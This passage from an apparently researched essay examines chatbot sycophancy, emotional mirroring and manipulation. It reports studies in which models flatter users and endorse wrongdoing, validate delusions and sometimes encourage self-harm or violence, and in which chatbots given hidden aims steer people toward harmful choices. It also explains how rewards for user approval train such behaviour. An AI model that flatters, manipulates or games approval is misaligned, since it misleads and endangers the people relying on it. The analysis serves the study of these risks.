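Evidence on newer models is mixed. Wang's course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026), found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers. But sycophancy differs between consumer apps and developer interfaces, so a score from one may not apply to the other.

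### Sycophantic advice about conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. When people replied to general requests for advice and took a clear position, they endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, and even the least sycophantic model far exceeded the human rate, according to The Decoder. The models also affirmed users in 51 per cent of the cases where members of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. When one user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, GPT-4o commended the intention to clean up.

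The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had judged the narrator wrong, then read a reply that either did or did not affirm the narrator's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the non-sycophantic ones.

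| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The researchers compared affirming advice with advice that did not affirm the user, rather than with no advice, so part of each difference may come from the non-affirming replies persuading people that they were wrong. In the live chats, nobody had established who was right, so some people who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to. The researchers also measured intentions, and people do not always apologise when they intend to.

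Still, the experiments help to separate the four acts. A reply's tone, whether warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, made no significant difference to either rating. The ratings shifted with whether the reply endorsed the person's actions. This suggests that a chatbot can be kind without distorting someone's judgement, although a warm style is not the same as naming or explaining a feeling.

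In an exploratory analysis in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. A reply could similarly keep Marta angry with her manager, without calling her anger right, just by leaving out that the manager had argued against the cuts.

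### Why training rewards agreement

Participants in the preprint's two experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. Ratings like these matter because developers use them in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model so that replies with higher scores become more likely. A simple version of the score might be

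reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

where w is the weight that the developer gives to users' approval. In an invented example, "You're right to be terrified" scores 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. A reply that corrects the colleague's mistake scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. If w is 0.2, the correction wins by 0.82 to 0.34. If w is 0.7, the agreeable reply wins by 0.69 to 0.62, and training will favour it.

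Timing makes this worse because Marta can click the thumbs-up button as soon as she reads the reply, but she may not discover that her colleague was wrong until next year, if ever.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

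OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its research on mirroring was not yet part of the release process. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause it. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier explanation in which OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

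The incentive extends beyond one company or one update. Cheng and colleagues examined datasets of human preferences that developers use for training and found that these also reward socially sycophantic replies.

### Chats with delusional users

Press reports of "AI psychosis" have relied largely on individual stories. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat logs of 19 users who had reportedly suffered psychological harm, some of whose cases the press had already covered. A Gemini model checked each of the logs' 391,562 messages for 28 behaviours, and in a sample of 560 its labels matched the researchers' majority view 78 per cent of the time.

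The paper describes more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. Both figures include summaries of what the user had said, which made up 36 per cent of messages and may amount to no more than Linehan's second level. But 37.5 per cent of messages gave the user or the conversation some grand significance. A chatbot could move from mirroring to endorsement within one message. In a common pattern, it rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and then told the user that they were unique and that their ideas had enormous implications.

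The logs also show that chatbots can acknowledge a feeling without discouraging users from acting on it. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their pain in 66 per cent of cases, but discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56 per cent. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10 per cent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind them in 60 per cent of cases, but discouraged violence in only 17 per cent. They encouraged it in 33 per cent, according to the main analysis, though another passage gives 17 per cent. Moore and colleagues note that talking about such thoughts can help patients, so acknowledging the feelings was not itself a mistake.

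The study cannot show that chatbots caused the delusions, and the researchers claim only correlations. They looked for people who had reported harm, left out logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group. If chatbots flatter everyone equally often, flattery alone does not explain why these users became deluded. The delusions may also have shaped the chatbots' replies, since a user who claims to have discovered faster-than-light travel is likely to get grand replies.

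A sample of 19 volunteers also can't show how common such cases are, but chatbots did endorse delusions in these logs of real conversations. GPT-4o accounted for 81 per cent of the chats, and the 12 per cent with GPT-5 also contained sycophancy and delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) provides a benchmark for such behaviour and argues for testing on long conversations that resemble vulnerable people's real use.

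### Recognising an empathic reply

Models that judge empathy well might be able to prevent these failures. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested judgements of empathy on 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three experts, three language models and a larger group of crowdworkers answered 21 questions drawn from four ways of assessing empathy. The questions included how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions and whether the supporter encouraged them to say more.

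The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' median agreement with each other was 0.58, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60. The crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less. But Gemini did badly on the question of whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.17, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.51.

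None of the 21 questions asked whether the emotion was warranted. A model can judge whether a reply validates Marta's fear from the conversation alone, but to judge whether her fear fits, it needs to know about her savings, her job prospects and the company's plans. A reply such as "You're right to be terrified, and I'm so sorry they'd leave you with nothing" might score high for validation while strengthening a false belief.

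A high score does not even show that the person felt heard. On the six questions where ratings could be compared with those of the people who had received the support, the experts' median agreement with the recipients was only 0.11. Crowdworkers agreed with them more, at 0.33, but perhaps only because crowdworkers and recipients both tended to give generous ratings.

### What validation can achieve

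Validation is still worth having. In their review of earlier work, Kumar and colleagues note that people often report feeling heard by chatbots. NHS Scotland advises clinicians that validation strengthens the working relationship and need not imply approval. It also recommends helping patients distinguish an experience from their explanations for it and the conclusions they draw.

That distinction could help Marta reconsider. A chatbot might tell her that anyone would be alarmed to hear they could leave with nothing, and then suggest checking the company's written terms. This acknowledges her fear without defending the colleague's claim, so she can give up the claim without having to admit she was foolish to be afraid. An immediate correction might make her defend herself instead. This is a plausible reading of clinical advice, not an experimental finding about chatbots.

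Calling a feeling understandable also claims less than calling it right, so a chatbot can do it honestly with less information. If Marta only wants to tell someone about her day, sympathy may be all she needs. But she has to answer the company by Friday, and she won't learn from sympathy that she would still get a smaller payment.

### How mirroring can persuade

Mirroring can also change the feeling it reflects. In the toy program, a fear of 30 fitted Marta's situation. Suppose she starts at 30, and each time she describes her fear the chatbot reflects it back in words that are 10 per cent stronger, which she then adopts. After eight exchanges her fear is

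30 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 64

The chatbot has made no claim about the company, yet her fear is now more than twice what her situation warrants. If its words were 10 per cent weaker each time, her fear would fall to about 13, and she might ignore a real danger. This could also happen, because the models in EXPRESS often chose weaker words than the writers had used.

The numbers are invented, and real users would not adopt every word. The experiments on conflicts tested endorsement of actions, so they do not show how strongly mirroring alone would affect users. But OpenAI admitted that its update fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions, which suggests that the risk is more than theoretical.

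Even accurate mirroring can mislead if it is selective. Suppose Marta writes that she is frightened about the rent but hopeful because the other local employer has started hiring. If the chatbot reflects only the fear, it tells her nothing false, but it draws her attention away from the hiring, which bears on her decision. The omission might not be an attempt to persuade, since models in CAREBench missed hope more often than human readers did.

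A persuader could also choose deliberately which feelings to reflect. An employer that wanted more people to leave could instruct its chatbot to dwell on every worry about staying and every hope about leaving, and to ignore the rest. Each reply would accurately reflect something Marta had written, so she might accept the offer believing that the chatbot had only listened.

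## Is an AI better placed to judge than a friend, a counselor or a stranger?

An employer's chatbot could steer Marta out of her job by reflecting back only some of her feelings. Her sister or a counsellor the employer pays could do the same. People also misread one another, so the gaps in a chatbot's knowledge are a reason to ask someone else only if that person is better placed to judge.

Suppose Marta could discuss the offer with an old friend, a counsellor she sees every week, a stranger on a train or a general-purpose chatbot. Each would typically have the following to go on:

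| | Friend | Counsellor | Stranger | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of her history | years of shared experience | what she has said in sessions | none | the chat and any stored notes |
| Independent sources about her situation | often several, such as her family or colleagues | few | none | few, unless she uploads documents |
| Power to ask | yes, over weeks | yes, and she expects it | yes, within the limits of politeness | yes, though it may not use it |
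| Feedback on past judgements | sees how her life turns out | sees her again next week | none | little |
| Training | none | years, under supervision | none | large amounts of text, and people's ratings of replies |
| Conflicts of interest | may want her to stay nearby | fees, or an employer who pays them | usually none | the operator's aims, and rewards for pleasing users |
| Accountability | could lose the friendship | answers to a professional body | none | the company may have to answer for it |

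The friend seems to have the best information about Marta, but psychologists have found that people read their friends less well than most of us would expect.

### Ickes's method

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the usual test of empathic accuracy. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, describe how it works:

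1. A camera records someone, called the target, in conversation.
2. The target watches the recording, which stops at certain points, and reports what they were thinking or feeling at each one.
3. Another person watches the recording with the same stops and guesses what the target reported. This can be the target's partner in the conversation or someone who was not there.
4. Independent judges compare each guess with the report. On a common scale, a guess gets 2 points for essentially the same content, 1 for similar content and 0 for anything else.

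The score is a percentage:

empathic accuracy = 100 × points earned / points possible

With ten stops, the maximum score is 20 points. Someone who scores 20 per cent has earned four points, perhaps by getting two thoughts exactly right or four roughly right.

In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that strangers average about 20 per cent accuracy when inferring another person's thoughts, and close friends about 30. Married couples do as well as friends or slightly better. The baseline is about 5 per cent, and there seems to be a ceiling at around 60. These are round figures given in conversation, but they suggest that even a close friend misses most of what goes through someone's mind. The test is demanding because it asks for passing thoughts, and noticing that Marta is frightened would be easier.

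In 1992, Stinson and Ickes compared how accurately male friends and male strangers inferred each other's thoughts. According to *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, the friends were more accurate mostly because they knew about each other's lives, which helped them follow thoughts about events in another place or time. Similar personalities and livelier conversation did not explain the difference. If Marta goes quiet when someone mentions rent, an old friend may remember that a landlord once evicted her. A stranger would lack this information, and so would a chatbot unless she had told it.

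A chatbot that only reads text is at less of a disadvantage than it might seem. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) reviews experiments in which people who only heard the person they were trying to read did about as well as people who also saw them. People with only a transcript did worse than those who could hear the words, but better than those who watched a silent video.

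Strangers can also fall back on stereotypes. When Hodges and Kezer asked 326 White American students to infer the thoughts of men from the Middle East, students whose guesses were more stereotypical were more accurate. This was the opposite of what the researchers had expected, perhaps because the students' stereotypes were less negative than they had assumed. But a stereotype only helps if it is roughly true of the person in question. The language model that took many female ChatGPT users for men was also relying on stereotypes, which were wrong for those users.

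### Does closeness make people overconfident?

Couples who have been together for a long time don't always read each other accurately. Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016), in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, filmed 155 couples, together for 12 years on average, discussing something they disagreed about. Partners scored only about 20 per cent on reading each other's thoughts and 21 per cent on feelings. These scores don't show that partners are no better than strangers, because the recording stopped every 90 seconds, whether or not anyone had had a distinct thought, and people may read each other differently during an argument.

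Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, compared how well spouses and strangers understood each other. They gave 24 married couples ambiguous phrases such as "What have you been up to?", which can express suspicion, irritation or friendly interest. One person said each phrase aloud, trying to convey a particular meaning, and listeners picked from four options. Spouses had no statistically significant advantage over strangers, but both speakers and listeners were more confident when the other person was their spouse. With so few couples, the experiment could have missed a small advantage. In a similar experiment with 60 students, friends did only marginally better than strangers.

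Savitsky and colleagues think people make an effort with strangers because they expect to be misunderstood, and relax with those they know. In another of their experiments, one person told another which objects to move in a grid. Some objects were visible only to the person moving them, so the speaker could not have meant those. The movers reached for one of these objects in 24 per cent of trials when the speaker was a friend and 15 per cent when the speaker was a stranger. The researchers add that closeness can also help, for example by making people comfortable enough to ask what the other person means.

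Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked one member of each of 57 dating couples to predict the other's answers to questionnaires about self-esteem, abilities, favourite activities and sexual history. Predictors were about 80 per cent confident on average. Their predictions correlated with their partners' answers at 0.51 to 0.59, but also with a randomly chosen person's answers at 0.24 to 0.49, so much of what they seemed to know about their partners was true of people in general. People in longer or more involved relationships tended to be more confident but were not consistently more accurate.

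Swann and Gill's explanation is that people feel they know someone when they have a rich picture of them, even if the details are irrelevant to the question. Someone might be sure that her boyfriend has had few sexual partners because he goes to church and gives to charity. The friend who knows that Marta is cheerful, generous and good in a crisis may feel sure that she would cope with losing her job, even though she would still need money for rent.

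A chatbot with a year of Marta's messages could have the same problem. It might have stored her recipes, her holiday plans and her opinion of her manager, but not her bank balance. A reply full of correct personal details could make Marta more confident in the chatbot, though these experiments do not show that language models themselves become more confident as they receive more of these details.

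### What therapists miss

Training and repeated meetings may not make a counsellor a better judge. Swann and Gill cite studies from the 1960s in which clinicians became increasingly confident in their impressions of clients while their accuracy stayed low. Hannan and colleagues found in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk for treatment failure* (2005) that therapists are also poor at predicting which clients will get worse.

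The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy gives figures that appear to come from this research. Of 550 clients, 7.6 per cent, or about 42, were worse off by the end of treatment. When researchers asked the therapists to predict which clients these would be, the licensed professionals identified none and the trainees identified one. Rules that compared clients' questionnaire answers with their expected progress identified 85 per cent of the clients who got worse by the third session.

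The therapists failed partly because few clients got worse. A therapist who predicts that nobody will get worse is right for 92 per cent of clients, so it is sensible to require strong evidence before predicting that someone will. The rules may also have raised many false alarms, as methods for detecting uncommon problems often do.

Therapists also fail to notice declines that have already happened, which base rates do not explain. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined a university counselling centre where clients rated their symptoms on a questionnaire before each session. At 70 sessions, a client's score was clearly worse than at the start of therapy. Only 21 per cent of the therapists' notes on those sessions recorded the decline, and two notes recorded an improvement. Even when a client's score had worsened by about twice as much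 since the previous session, only 32 per cent of notes mentioned it.

Some therapists may have noticed the decline and not written it down. Still, the clients had reported it on paper, and the scores were often in their files. Therapists usually entered the scores after the session, and the centre had no system to alert them. The information did little good if nothing prompted the therapist to look at it, which could also be true of the notes in a chatbot's memory.

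### How feedback helps

Several things can correct a counsellor's mistakes. A supervisor may notice that the counsellor has taken Marta's silence for calm. At the next session, Marta can say that last week's advice made her feel worse. A questionnaire shows changes that neither of them has mentioned. Hatfield and colleagues cite studies by the psychologist Michael Lambert in which alerting therapists to a client's decline improved results for clients who were not progressing as expected.

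The questionnaire works by comparing the client's answers to the same questions each time. This takes no special insight, so a chatbot could do it. But only four of the 36 American therapists who answered a survey by Hatfield and colleagues mentioned rating scales as a way of telling that a client had got worse.

Feedback can also serve someone other than the client. Lambert (2015) recalls that tracking clients' progress offered an insurance company a way to focus its oversight on clients who were not responding to treatment and to employ fewer people. That may suit clients, but an insurer could use the same scores to decide whose treatment to stop paying for. If her employer's chatbot asked Marta every week how anxious she was, it would matter just as much who could see her answers.

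Without feedback, people have little idea how well they are supporting someone. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 Americans offered support to a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job. The participants then rated themselves, and another model rated what they had written.

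| | Participants who said they had done this well | Participants the model rated as doing it effectively |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the other person to say more | 74% | 18% |
| Showed understanding | 87% | 9% |

The gap may be partly due to the model being a strict judge. Independent human raters tended to rank conversations in a similar order to the model, but that does not show that they would have been as strict. Strictness also would not explain why people's ratings of themselves had almost no relationship to the model's ratings.

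The experiment measured how well people express empathy, not how accurately they read feelings, but it does suggest that a friend's sense of having understood Marta is poor evidence that she felt understood. After personalised feedback from a language model coach, 22 per cent of participants improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3 per cent of those who had no coaching. Hodges and colleagues report that feedback is also one of the few things that seem to improve empathic accuracy.

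### The case for the chatbot

A chatbot's main advantage is its broad knowledge. Marta's friend may know three people who took redundancy, while a language model has learned from many people's accounts, as well as from guides to pensions and employment law. It can therefore point out dangers that neither Marta nor her friend has heard of. In some tests, models have also judged storytellers' emotions at least as precisely as students did, and estimated personality from Facebook posts about as well as the users' friends did.

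A chatbot can also ask about money without embarrassment, and ask again next week. It has no friendship to protect, whereas people sometimes avoid noticing what would hurt them. Hodges and colleagues describe a study in which people became worse at reading their romantic partners when the couple discussed how attractive other people were. Similarly, a friend who would miss Marta might not notice how much she wants to move away.

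### The case against it

A chatbot that has read about many redundancies may still know little about Marta's case. A friend who works at the same company may know that the manager threatens cuts every spring and never makes them. The chatbot has only Marta's account, and if she has misunderstood the terms, it may have no way to find out.

The chatbot was trained on many accounts of how redundancies turned out, but it seldom receives reports of what happened to the people it advised. Its developer could collect reports from users who come back, and with enough users these would outnumber the cases any counsellor sees in a career. But the users who come back may be unusual. In an invented example, 100,000 people ask about redundancy, and fear of staying fits the situation of 40,000. Of those, 3 per cent return to report that they lost their jobs and want more help, while only 0.5 per cent of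 the others return. Fear would then fit 80 per cent of the users who return, compared with 40 per cent of everyone who asked.

reports from people whose situation the fear fitted = 40,000 × 0.03 = 1,200

reports from everyone else = 60,000 × 0.005 = 300

A developer who relied on these 1,500 reports would conclude that the fear fits 80 per cent of users when it fits only 40 per cent. The chatbot would then frighten more people than it should. A counsellor has a milder form of this problem. Clients who stop coming don't tell her how things went, but she can telephone them.

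An AI's errors also spread further. If Marta's friend is too gloomy about finding work at 52, he misleads Marta and perhaps a few others, whereas a widely used model whose answers are too gloomy could mislead everyone who sends it a similar message. Marta also knows her friend well enough to discount his gloom, but she may not know what instructions an operator has given the chatbot or what the operator gains if she leaves.

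None of the four is best placed to judge everything. The chatbot probably knows more than the others about redundancy in general, and a good friend knows more about Marta's circumstances. A counsellor who tracks Marta's answers from week to week is most likely to notice that her fear is growing. Judging whether the fear fits her situation takes all three kinds of knowledge, so the chatbot's general knowledge doesn't make up for its ignorance of her savings.

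### Is a stranger's reserve the right model?

A considerate stranger on a train might tell Marta that he had heard of people regretting such offers, ask whether she had taken advice, and say no more. He would not tell her that she ought to be terrified. A chatbot often knows as little about her as he does, so it could reasonably be just as reserved. It might even judge better that way, if Savitsky and colleagues are right that people take more care with someone when they don't assume that person shares their views.

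But strangers keep quiet partly for reasons that do not apply to a chatbot. Nobody has asked the man on the train for advice, he may know nothing about redundancy, and he will get off at the next stop. Marta has asked the chatbot a direct question, and it may have relevant information. If what she says reveals that she is about to sign away part of her pension without realising it, the chatbot ought to tell her, as even a stranger should.

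An AI is more like an adviser on a telephone helpline. She has never met the caller, hears one side of the story and may never find out what happened, but she knows the subject and asks a list of questions before saying how serious the problem is. She can be frank about what the law allows an employer to do but cautious about what losing the job would mean to the caller. A supervisor can listen to her calls, and the caller knows which organisation she works for. A chatbot that copied only her confident manner would lack what makes it reasonable to trust her.

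## Does knowing enough to judge fit also give the means to manipulate?

By the end of a call, a good helpline adviser would know about Marta's rent, children, savings and deadline. Someone who wanted to push Marta out of her job would ask about much the same things. This suggests a dilemma for any persuader that tries to evoke only fitting emotions:

1. To judge whether an emotion fits a person's situation, a persuader needs detailed knowledge of her circumstances and stakes.
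2. A persuader with that knowledge also knows how to move her against her interests.
3. A persuader without it will often evoke emotions that do not fit, which is unfair to her.
4. So a persuader either knows too little to be fair or knows enough to exploit her.

Being able to exploit someone is different from doing it. Marta's oldest friend has been able to exploit her for years, but Marta has better reason to trust her friend's motives than those of a company that runs a chatbot. The conclusion also leaves out a worse possibility, that a persuader could know too little to be fair to Marta but enough to exploit her.

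### Farina's argument

Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, describes a version of the dilemma for emotion recognition. In her version, a system knows too little if it cannot reliably recognise what people feel. Someone using it to manipulate people could not confirm that the manipulation had worked. Farina thinks technical progress may remove this obstacle, for example by training a system on one person's ordinary facial expressions. A system that recognised people's emotions accurately and could predict what they would do next would know too much.

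Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suitably designed AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour.
2. Emotions influence how people deliberate about what to do.
3. So these systems can interfere with people's deliberation.
4. People's capacity to deliberate is what justifies calling them autonomous.
5. So these systems can restrict people's autonomy.

Farina supports the first premise with an imaginary recommender system designed to increase a user's screen time. It learns that the user stays longer and posts more when angry, learns which articles anger her, and shows her those. The example is plausible, but the system doesn't need to know very much. Farina concedes in a footnote that today's imperfect tools could already manipulate people if they recognise some emotions and link them to behaviour. If so, people are at risk well before any system knows too much.

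For the second premise, she draws on two accounts of moral deliberation. On the stronger account, a moral judgement is an emotion, and reasoning only justifies it afterwards, so anyone who controlled a person's emotions would control their judgements. But this would apply to Sojourner Truth's speech as much as to Farina's recommender, and it would leave little independent deliberation to protect. On the more moderate account, emotions make people's values more salient to them, so evoking a fitting emotion could improve someone's deliberation. If Marta had not thought about how she would pay the rent, some fear might help her decide.

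The third step therefore depends on what Farina means by manipulation. She follows the philosopher Michael Klenk, who holds that people are manipulated when an injustice gives them feelings or beliefs they would not otherwise have had. Typically, the injustice is that they cannot see the influencer's reasons, because the influencer either hides them or does not care enough to make them visible. By contrast, a friend who knows you want to take up running and texts to suggest a morning run influences you without manipulating you.

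The first premise already includes this injustice, so the argument is sound but does not show that knowing a person's emotions is what restricts her autonomy. The friend who suggests a run also uses personal knowledge. On Farina's account, hiding the reason for an appeal can make it manipulative even if the emotion fits. Suppose Marta's employer has told its chatbot to reduce staff, and the chatbot evokes a fear that fits her situation without mentioning this aim. Farina could call that manipulation, but it might not count as manipulation under Noggle's definition if the employer believed the fear was appropriate and relevant to her decision.

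Farina's recommender also lacks much of the information needed to judge fit. Its data show that anger keeps the user online, but not whether she has anything to be angry about. Knowing what moves someone only partly overlaps with knowing her situation, and the second premise of the original dilemma holds only to the extent that they overlap.

### Does personal information make a model more persuasive?

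If knowing someone gave a persuader much more power over her, models with personal information should be clearly more persuasive than models without it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 600 online debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another person on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then measured whether participants had moved towards their opponent's side.

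| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent, compared with a human without the facts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without the facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with the facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with the facts was clearly more persuasive than the human baseline. But to learn what the facts added, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without them:

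1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The facts therefore raised the odds by an estimated 49 per cent. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. In an *Author Correction* published in September 2026, the researchers gave a P value of 0.07 and a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. They now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personal information gave GPT-4 an advantage.

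A much larger study found that personalisation had a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the models. The simplest put the participant's initial rating and reasons for it in the prompt. The other two used these and nine further details, such as age and party affiliation, to train the model or to select its most persuasive replies.

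On average, personalisation moved people by an extra 0.43 of a point, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive, more than five times as much. This required no information about the user. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A chatbot could therefore mislead Marta with many statistics about redundancy, some of them false, without knowing anything about her.

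Other results are mixed. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its generic ones, even when it had more personal details. But the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were generally more persuasive. The effect varied with the trait and the subject, and was larger for openness and extraversion.

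Incorrect information about the recipient can make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic donation appeals in two studies with appeals written for the recipient and appeals written for someone with a different profile. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not the other. Appeals written for the wrong profile did worse than generic ones in both.

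A persuader that guesses people's traits might therefore gain little. Suppose a correct guess raises donations by 10 per cent and a wrong one lowers them by 10 per cent. If the persuader guesses right 59 per cent of the time, as a model working from Facebook posts might, the average gain is

0.59 × 10% − 0.41 × 10% = 1.8%

It would gain more from asking people about themselves, provided that they answered truthfully.

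Personalisation may also affect people in ways that a single conversation does not reveal. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third group's had neither. Repeated use contributed more than personalisation to several changes, including how close people felt to the AI. But personalisation affected how participants sought advice and shared information. If it leads some users to disclose more, a system that uses a profile could gain information that improves the profile.

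These results give limited evidence about an appeal to Marta. Most of the persuasion experiments concerned political opinions, and knowing someone's age or party affiliation may not help much in predicting which argument will convince them. Marta's savings, by contrast, bear directly on her decision. Only someone who knows her finances can write with confidence, "Your savings would run out by the end of February." That sentence may frighten her more than any general warning, which would make the appeal more persuasive, but if it is true, it also gives her grounds for the fear. Whether the chatbot treats her fairly then depends on what else it tells her, such as how long she might be unemployed if she left.

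### Chatbots with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when a chatbot's aims conflict with the user's interests. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

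One version had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden target and earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative version and 13 per cent with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60 per cent of cases with the manipulative versions and either 28 or 36 per cent with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). The list of tactics barely affected how often people switched. Most participants also rated the manipulative versions as helpful.

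All three versions of the chatbot, including the helpful one, had the participant's scores on a ten-question personality test. Because nobody talked to a manipulative chatbot that lacked the scores, the experiment cannot show whether knowing someone's personality makes manipulation more effective. It does show that chatbots with much the same information about a user can have opposite effects when given different aims.

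The manipulative versions could also identify the best option for the user, because it was the one that earned no points. A chatbot could likewise identify the emotion that fits Marta's situation and evoke a different one. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the manipulative versions also had instructions to reason about the user's emotions and vulnerabilities, and the participants had little to lose, since they were deciding for an imaginary person.

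In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) varied whether a chatbot had a profile of the user. They had 1,035 people ask for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. Some chatbots had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI, some had a hidden benevolent aim, and some had no hidden aim. In three of the six conditions, the chatbot had a profile that included the participant's personality, values and goals.

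People who talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. This figure combines chatbots with and without a profile. The prompts assigned the manipulative chatbots tactics at random, such as appeals to fear, guilt or scarcity, so the chatbots could not choose the tactic that best suited the user.

The researchers then asked four models to predict how much each person's belief would change, based on the conversation and the person's initial rating. Adding a profile of the person barely helped. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the actual changes fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. The conversations may already have contained the useful parts of the profile, but these results do not suggest that a detailed profile shows a model how to change someone's beliefs.

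### Exploitation can need less knowledge than fairness

To judge whether a fear fits, a persuader has to get several things roughly right, while one successful appeal may be enough to exploit someone. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates the difference. Suppose that judging whether fear of staying fits Marta's situation depends on five facts, and a chatbot has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each. Suppose also that it has five manipulative appeals to try, each with a 30 per cent chance of working. If these chances are independent,

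chance of getting all five facts right = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

chance that at least one appeal works = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The real difference is smaller than in these figures. A mistake about a minor fact might not change whether the fear fits, and Marta might stop trusting the chatbot after two failed appeals. But the structure is realistic, because a fair adviser has to consider the dangers of both leaving and staying, while a manipulator can pick whichever danger is useful and ignore the rest.

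A manipulator also finds out sooner whether it has succeeded. If the employer's chatbot wants Marta to accept, it can see by Friday whether she has. A chatbot that aims to evoke only fitting fear seldom learns how things turned out. Training a model to get signatures would therefore be much easier than training it to evoke fitting emotions. The model wouldn't need to be given a profile of each user. If users who mention rent and children tend to sign after an alarming reply, training that rewards signatures could teach the model to alarm those users and speak calmly to the others.

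Even ambiguous information can be useful to a persuader. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the headset sent the model data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, with or without the person's knowledge. These signals cannot identify an emotion, since a racing heart may mean fear, anger or enthusiasm.

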